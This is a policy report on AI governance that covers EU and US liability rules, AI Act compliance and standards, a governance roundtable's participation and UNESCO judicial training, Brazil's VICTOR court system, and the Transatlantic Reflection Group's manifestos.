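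In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, and neither contained Parliament's strict liability for operators. The AI Liability Directive would have kept liability based on fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned this proposal in 2025 after concluding that governments and Parliament were unlikely to agree on it.

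The other proposal, a revised Product Liability Directive, became law in 2024. It classifies software, including AI, as a product and holds manufacturers responsible for defects caused by updates they control. A court can order the carmaker to hand over the logs, and if the carmaker refuses, the court presumes the car was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules make the claim of the pedestrian in the example much easier to prove.

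The new rules cover only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Cars already on the road generally stay under the 1985 directive.

The EU's revised product liability rules cover mainly death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A defendant who spends an extra year in prison because of a faulty risk score, or an applicant whom a hiring program unfairly rejects, has suffered none of these, unless the experience caused a medically recognised psychological injury. The proposed AI Liability Directive could have helped both of them, because it would have applied to fault claims under national law whatever the type of damage. Its withdrawal therefore did the most harm to people who already found it hardest to prove their case. The AI Act does not fill the gap, since it allows regulators to fine companies but gives victims no right to compensation.

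In the United States, liability for AI is mostly a matter of state law and court decisions. Judges often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, and the institute has started a project on AI liability. The project's reporters, Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan, introduced it in the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### One product in two markets

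The compliance problem is easier to see with a hypothetical American company that wants to sell the same applicant-ranking software in Chicago and Madrid. The AI Act treats such software as high-risk.

The company can't avoid the EU's rules by staying in Chicago. Panellists in Mondaq's *Notes from the Field* pointed out that the AI Act, like the GDPR, is meant to apply to companies wherever they are, and advised them to start building internal compliance tools early. To serve its Madrid customer, the company must manage risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the program so that a person can overrule it. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law as of October 2025, according to Orrick's *Navigating Global AI Compliance* (2025), which counted more than 160 AI-specific state laws, some on employment.

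The company could build one version to the strictest rules it faces anywhere, or maintain several. A single version is simpler to test and explain, but American customers then pay for European paperwork. The paperwork can also cause trouble, because an EU regulator wants to see a file in which engineers candidly list the program's weaknesses, and a rejected applicant's lawyer would demand the same file in an American lawsuit. The roundtable's organisers were aware of a similar problem by 2022, when Schildkraut was to moderate a compliance panel that would discuss document retention. The programme described future regulations as ones that "may lack internal coherence, and seem likely to differ markedly across jurisdictions".

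Technical standards are supposed to turn such duties into something an engineer can check. In American employment law, for example, federal agencies were using a 1978 rule of thumb when the roundtable met in 2021. They generally treated a selection rate for one group below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. Say the program shortlists 60 of 200 men, or 30%, and 21 of 100 women, or 21%. The ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7, which is below 0.8 and would generally count as evidence of discrimination. The AI Act also requires the company to look for bias in its data but sets no such threshold, so the company has to find one elsewhere.

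The three standards bodies in the roundtable's programme supply that sort of answer with different degrees of authority:

- **NIST** is part of the US government, but its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It helps a company organise the work of finding, measuring and reducing risks, and leaves most of the thresholds to the company.
- **IEEE** publishes standards that bind nobody until a buyer writes them into a contract or a legislator into a law.
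- **CEN-CENELEC** is a pair of European standards organisations with an official role under EU law. If the Commission formally recognises one of their standards and the company follows it, regulators presume that the company has met the matching duty in the AI Act.

That presumption makes CEN-CENELEC's work the most valuable of the three to the company, even though following the standards is optional. A speaker's biography in EuroDIG's *Regulating emerging technologies* (2022) describes CEN-CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, as creating the Act's "conformity assessment". More exactly, the committee writes the standards, and for hiring software the company itself usually does the assessment. eucrim reports that the Spanish legislator Ibán García del Blanco had suggested a very different approach in 2020, with a European agency for AI and a European certificate of ethical compliance.

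International standards might save the company from doing everything twice. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* lists a talk by Tabassi on NIST's framework and another on UNESCO's Recommendation in the same session. A shared vocabulary and test methods would help, but they would not settle how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, because Madrid and Chicago can measure the gap in the same way and still set different limits.

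The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed that August. Most of the high-risk duties, including those for hiring software, were due on 2 August 2026. That date may no longer hold, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission's main reason was that the standards were late, so companies would have had to comply before they had been told how to check their compliance.

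## Participation online, the judges' course and the manifesto

The roundtable had a little over 80 participants in 2019. When it moved online in 2020, it drew more than 700 from five continents, by AEA-EAL's count. The programme for the December 2022 edition gives a total of more than 3,600 people from 120 countries since 2019.

### Who could take part

There seems to be no separate figure for 2021. Subtracting the first two editions from the total leaves about 2,800 people, four times the 2020 audience, but this is a rough guess. It may be too high because the organisers may have counted everyone who registered, while AEA-EAL may have counted only those who attended, and a good share of people who register for free webinars usually don't attend. The total could also include smaller events between the annual meetings. The estimate could instead be too low if the organisers counted returning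 attendees only once. If 300 people from 2020 came back, for example, the 2021 audience was about 3,100.

The number of countries is hard to interpret too, because it would still be 120 if 100 of them had sent one person each. The session times offer a better test of who could realistically attend. NYU School of Law announced both editions in New York time, which converts as follows:

| City | 16–17 November 2020 | 6–7 December 2021 |
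|---|---|---|
| New York | 11:00–14:30 | 10:30–14:30 |
| Brussels | 17:00–20:30 | 16:30–20:30 |
| Nairobi | 19:00–22:30 | 18:30–22:30 |
| Delhi | 21:30–01:00 | 21:00–01:00 |
| Singapore | 00:00–03:30 the next day | 23:30–03:30 |

The 2021 notice from STOA also gives a 16:30 start in Brussels. These hours suited the Americas and Europe and were tolerable in East Africa, but a judge in Singapore would have had to stay up until 3:30 a.m. two nights in a row. People who watched the 2020 recording later could not vote in the polls or ask questions. The online format removed the cost of airfare and hotels, which matters a great deal to a judge in Nairobi, but it helped participants in Asia much less.

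Registration also became more open. In 2019 TFS had invited at least some of the participants, but in 2021 anyone who found NYU's notice could sign up through a public link. The link led to a Zoom webinar, where the audience can normally type questions but can't speak unless the host allows it. Most of the online audience probably just watched, unlike the 2019 working groups, though people may have taken a more active part in the breakouts.

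The speakers came from far fewer places than the audience. Published accounts of the 2020 edition name a Greek, a Swede and an American. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of TFS, later recalled a "very powerful and inspirational call to action" that year from Isabela Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, so at least one judge probably spoke. The few people named in the 2021 announcements were all from the Council of Europe or an American law firm. The 2022 programme, which is complete enough for a count, lists 55 people, including moderators. Only Ferrari and Lilian Itemba, a judge of the High Court of Tanzania, had posts outside Europe and North America. They shared a 15-minute session near the end of the second day, at half past nine in the evening in Tanzania.

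Later editions kept part of the online format. In 2022, the first day took place both at the European Parliament in Brussels and online, and the second was online only. The organisers offered interpretation into French and Spanish, but they kept nearly the same hours, which were little better for participants in Asia. For the 2024 edition, *A collective effort for accountability in AI governance* (Iliadis, 2024) invited people to an interactive livestream of the whole day.

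The 2025 edition brought 140 people to London, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). An announcement on the OECD's AI site, *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025), promised another livestream. But only the morning consisted of plenary panels. In the afternoon, participants discussed unacceptable AI risks and serious incidents behind closed doors, and outsiders could only read published summaries. The organisers had a reason to close these sessions, since people tend to speak more frankly in private, but doing so brought back much of the 2019 arrangement, in which a small group did the work.

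### The course for judges

The roundtable could also reach people through its projects. Prateek Sibal, who led AI projects in UNESCO's digital transformation section, told the Internet Governance Forum that at the 2020 roundtable, UNESCO and the other participants had come up with the idea of working on AI. UNESCO had been training judges for years on freedom of expression and the safety of journalists, and it now began developing a free online course on AI and the rule of law.

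UNESCO and TFS developed the course. IAU's *Unesco MOOC Artificial Intelligence and The Rule of Law* lists three supporters: the National Judicial College, IEEE SA and Cetic.br, a Brazilian centre that collects internet statistics. The Open Society Foundations and UNESCO's fund for free expression and journalists' safety provided the money. Bar and Bench's *UNESCO announces open registration for new online course on AI* gives a start date of 14 March 2022. The course ran for six weeks, then stayed online in a self-paced format. Anyone who finished all six modules received a certificate.

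The course modules cover why AI matters to justice systems, how courts are adopting it, online courts, algorithmic bias, human rights, and AI ethics and governance. On paper, the course was considerably more international than the meeting that produced it. It was available in seven languages, compared with three for the 2022 roundtable. According to IndiaAI, an Indian government site, it had 20 speakers, including sitting judges from supreme courts and human rights courts, and included examples from India, Brazil, Senegal and Kenya.

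According to the leaflet from Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, the course does not consider AI's effect on substantive law or whether legal doctrine has to change. This was a large gap, since a judge could finish all six modules without learning who should pay when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The omission may have been sensible, because liability law differs from country to country. But Benes Aldana, whose college hosted the course, thought judges needed this kind of training. Aldana also wanted them to consider how defamation law applies to AI-generated speech and how realistic fake videos affect the rules of evidence. The college was planning its own week-long course that would cover self-driving cars, and worked with specialists at the University of Nevada, Reno.

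There was clearly some demand for AI training. IndiaAI cites a UNESCO survey of 1,265 judges, prosecutors and other judicial staff in 100 countries, in which 85% wanted to learn about AI. People who answer a survey on training are probably keener on it than their colleagues, so the true share may be lower.

The best figure for the course's reach is over 5,900 judicial operators in 142 countries, from the European Training Platform's undated profile *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*. "Reached" could mean anything from opening an account to earning a certificate. Free online courses often have completion rates below 15%, which here would mean fewer than 900 certificates, though people studying for their own profession may persist longer. UNESCO does not seem to have published a completion rate or an evaluation. Ferrari and Itemba's 2022 session was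 due to discuss what people had learned from the course, but the programme contains only the question, not the answers.

*Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts* (Depieri and Meier, 2025) cites a 2023 UNESCO survey of 563 people in 96 countries who work in or around the courts. Of the judicial operators among them, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% reported institutional guidelines or rules on chatbots. The survey does not show whether the judges' course worked, because UNESCO did not compare people who had taken it with people who hadn't.

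UNESCO has since developed a new, larger-scale course with the University of Oxford, free for a maximum of 100,000 judges and judicial professionals (Exeter College, 2026). It takes about 18 hours over six modules, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Faculty of Law co-creates new online course on AI*. The course covers decisions that judges have to make, such as whether to admit AI-generated evidence and how far to rely on decision-support tools.

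### VICTOR at Brazil's Supreme Court

UNESCO had previewed its first course on 7 December 2021, from 15:30 to 16:30 UTC, in an online session of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed conference on internet policy. If the roundtable's second day began at the same hour as its first, the session coincided with its opening, which Miailhe must have missed. The session began late because the forum's website had crashed. Edward Asante, president of the West African regional court, was on the programme, but the forum's report (Internet Governance Forum, 2021) lists only Miailhe, Ferrari and Aldana as presenters.

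Ferrari described VICTOR, an AI system at Brazil's Supreme Court, which had started the project with the University of Brasília in late 2017. She was describing another court's software, since the transcript places her on a regional federal court, although the forum's report calls her a Supreme Court judge.

The caseload was the reason for it. Ferrari put the country's total at around 80 million lawsuits, one for every 2.6 inhabitants, with about 60,000 appeals a year reaching the Supreme Court. The court hears an appeal only if it has "general repercussion", meaning that it matters to society beyond the two parties. Staff therefore had to open each file, find the important documents among scans in various formats, and work out whether the appeal met the test or raised a question the court had already dealt with.

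VICTOR first turns the scanned images into text, then separates and labels the main documents, and then compares the appeal with the court's most common themes, using patterns from past decisions. Finally, it suggests an answer, which a member of staff accepts or rejects. According to Ferrari, the job used to take staff 44 minutes and took VICTOR about five seconds.

Saving 44 minutes on each of 60,000 appeals a year would free 44,000 hours, the full-time work of about 25 people, but only if nobody checked VICTOR's suggestions. Ten minutes of checking per appeal would reduce the saving to 34,000 hours. That is still worth having in a country where, as Ferrari said, some cases take 30 years, but VICTOR speeds up only one step in one court.

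Ferrari was enthusiastic about AI in courts but had two serious complaints. First, the court did not tell the parties when it used VICTOR, on the grounds that it was still testing the system, so they could not challenge the result. Second, the human check was weaker than it looked, because people tend to trust a machine's suggestion as scientific. Ferrari called this "algorithmic bias", but researchers usually call it automation bias and use "algorithmic bias" for systems whose results are unfair to some groups. If VICTOR wrongly matched an appeal to a question that the court had already settled, and a busy clerk agreed, the appellant could lose the chance of a hearing without learning that software was involved.

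The complaint about secrecy still applied four years later. For the master's dissertation *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, Coelho (2025) used documents, interviews and an 11-question questionnaire sent to the court. Coelho concluded that VICTOR had made the court significantly faster, but that the court did not publish the system's inferences, which an internal team controlled. Some of the evidence for the gains comes from the people who run the system, so the finding about secrecy is probably more reliable.

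Other Brazilian courts have gone much further than sorting appeals. Depieri and Meier report that in 2023 the courts declared 140 AI projects, more than half of them still in planning or early development. In April 2025 one labour court's tool, Galileu, drafted 1,954 decisions, or about 108 per working day. Officials say that people supervise such drafts, but Depieri and Meier doubt that anyone can audit them all properly. A state court in Ceará was developing software to predict which victims of domestic violence will suffer it again. Ferrari had argued that mistakes in criminal law are unacceptable and that courts should use AI in safer areas, and this project seems worryingly close to the uses Ferrari advised against.

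Parties may also suspect that a court used AI but be unable to prove it. Early in 2025 a lawyer in São Paulo asked a court to annul a decision because ChatGPT had rated the chance that AI wrote it as "medium to large". The court rightly found the evidence insufficient, since a chatbot's opinion on who wrote a text is close to worthless. But if courts disclosed their use of AI, the lawyer would not have needed to ask a chatbot. New national rules from 2025 ban tools that pose an "excessive risk", but the court that develops a tool first assesses its risk, and a national committee can overrule that assessment.

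Miailhe wanted judges to move "from principles to practice", by which he meant giving them tests and procedures to use in a case. His example was electronic discovery between a large corporation and a small company. Suppose the corporation searches its files with software and hands over 6,000 relevant documents. The small company cannot tell how many the software missed. With an agreed test, the judge could order a random sample of 1,000 from the 400,000 documents the software rejected. If ten turn out to be relevant, the software probably missed about 4,000, and its recall is around 60%. The small company can then ask for a better search.

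This is a good example because the test is easy to run and each side can check it. VICTOR would be harder to test, since lawyers can disagree about whether an appeal matters to society. Ferrari also doubted that AI could ever be fully transparent or accountable, and suggested that judges ask developers whether a simpler method, such as a decision tree, would work. The forum's report found no "clear point of disagreement" among the speakers. That seems a little generous, because better standards would not have resolved Ferrari's complaint that nobody told the parties.

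### The manifesto and its companion

The manifesto was more about power than about courtrooms. *Democracy through law* (Nemitz, 2021) traces it to a conversation in late 2020 between Paul Nemitz and Konstantinos Karachalios, IEEE's director of standardisation. Nemitz was a principal adviser in the European Commission's justice department but took part in a personal capacity. After rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the two began inviting people to a "Transatlantic Reflection Group". From March the group met online for two hours on the last Friday of each month, with Economou as facilitator. Nemitz wrote the first draft of the manifesto, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, wrote the second. They aimed to publish it in time for President Biden's visit to Brussels in June.

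The Transatlantic Reflection Group's *A Manifesto in Defense of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2021) is dated 14 June and credits 13 contributors, including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. According to the manifesto, a few technology companies have become "private corporate hegemons" that control much of what people hear in public debate, collect data on a huge scale, and use their wealth to keep regulators away. It argues that governments want the economic benefits and act too slowly, so small adjustments to existing law will not be enough.

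Seventeen demands follow, in five groups:

- **Competition and taxation:** stop dominant companies from buying up emerging rivals, train regulators in AI, and tax digital companies where they make their profits.
- **Data:** set quality rules for the data behind high-impact AI, keep biometric data out of manipulative systems, and open up data that serves the public interest.
- **Fundamental rights:** protect due process and children's rights, limit companies' ability to escape liability, and let supervisors inspect algorithms despite claims of secrecy.
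- **Independence:** fund independent researchers and civil society, and set up open benchmarks that check AI systems against democratic values.
- **Security:** monitor new risks, and work towards a treaty on military AI.

The manifesto also calls for technology-neutral laws, as attendees had in November 2020, and accepts that the law may place heavier duties on big companies than on small ones. The European Commission had already proposed extra duties for the largest platforms in the Digital Markets Act in December 2020.

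WU Vienna's *Manifesto In Defense of Democracy and the Rule of Law* reports more than 125 signatories and names the roundtable as the project's funder. The signatories include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and Eva Kaili, then chair of STOA. Judges from Peru and El Salvador also signed, so support was wider than "transatlantic" suggests. The September 2022 list includes at least three people twice, and signatories supported only the "general gist", so nobody can tell how many supported any particular demand.

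The manifesto names no company and cites no study to support its claims about technology companies. It's easy to agree that a handful of firms dominate search and social media, but showing that they endanger democracy would take evidence that they changed how people vote or how parliaments act, beyond what television and ordinary party politics would have done anyway. In his own essay, Nemitz makes the bolder claim that hostility to regulation and faith in technology combined with populism to undermine democracy until a mob stormed Congress. But the rioters wanted to overturn an election that the losing president falsely said was stolen, and a dislike of regulation seems a remote cause by comparison. Nemitz does say that the other members may not share these motives.

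The diagnosis also fits the courts badly. A supreme court and a public university built VICTOR, so taxing the technology giants or blocking their takeovers would not help an appellant whose case the system misfiled. Meeting the demand that supervisors be able to inspect government algorithms would help more, but few countries have a supervisor with power over their highest court.

The manifesto calls for general laws, with the details left partly to "transparent standard setting processes". Large companies can afford to send engineers to every standards committee, while a charity or a small firm usually can't. Without funding for other participants, the companies the manifesto is meant to restrain could end up writing much of the detail. Karachalios worked for a standards body, and Economou and another contributor, Bruce Hedin, worked for H5, so the group knew standard setting well and also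 had an interest in its growth.

None of this refutes the manifesto, and its more modest demands hold up well without the rhetoric. Regulators need access and technical skill to check what a company tells them, however large the company is and whether or not it threatens democracy.

The group's next text was more practical. John Cabot University's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the manifesto was published in Rome on 10 October 2022 and makes ten recommendations. These include clear bans on AI that violates fundamental rights, priority for the public interest over intellectual property claims, and penalties for executives as well as companies. Nemitz was due to discuss the manifesto with Rebecca Kelly Slaughter of the US Federal Trade Commission in a 20-minute session at the 2022 roundtable.

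beSpacific's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of ‘Artificial Intelligence’* (2023) notes that the *European Law Journal* published the text a year later. The journal had also printed the first manifesto, and its editor-in-chief had signed it, so publication there isn't an independent endorsement. Another of the ten recommendations was a transatlantic observatory where people could report AI incidents. Three years later, participants at the London roundtable were still discussing the need for common reporting systems.
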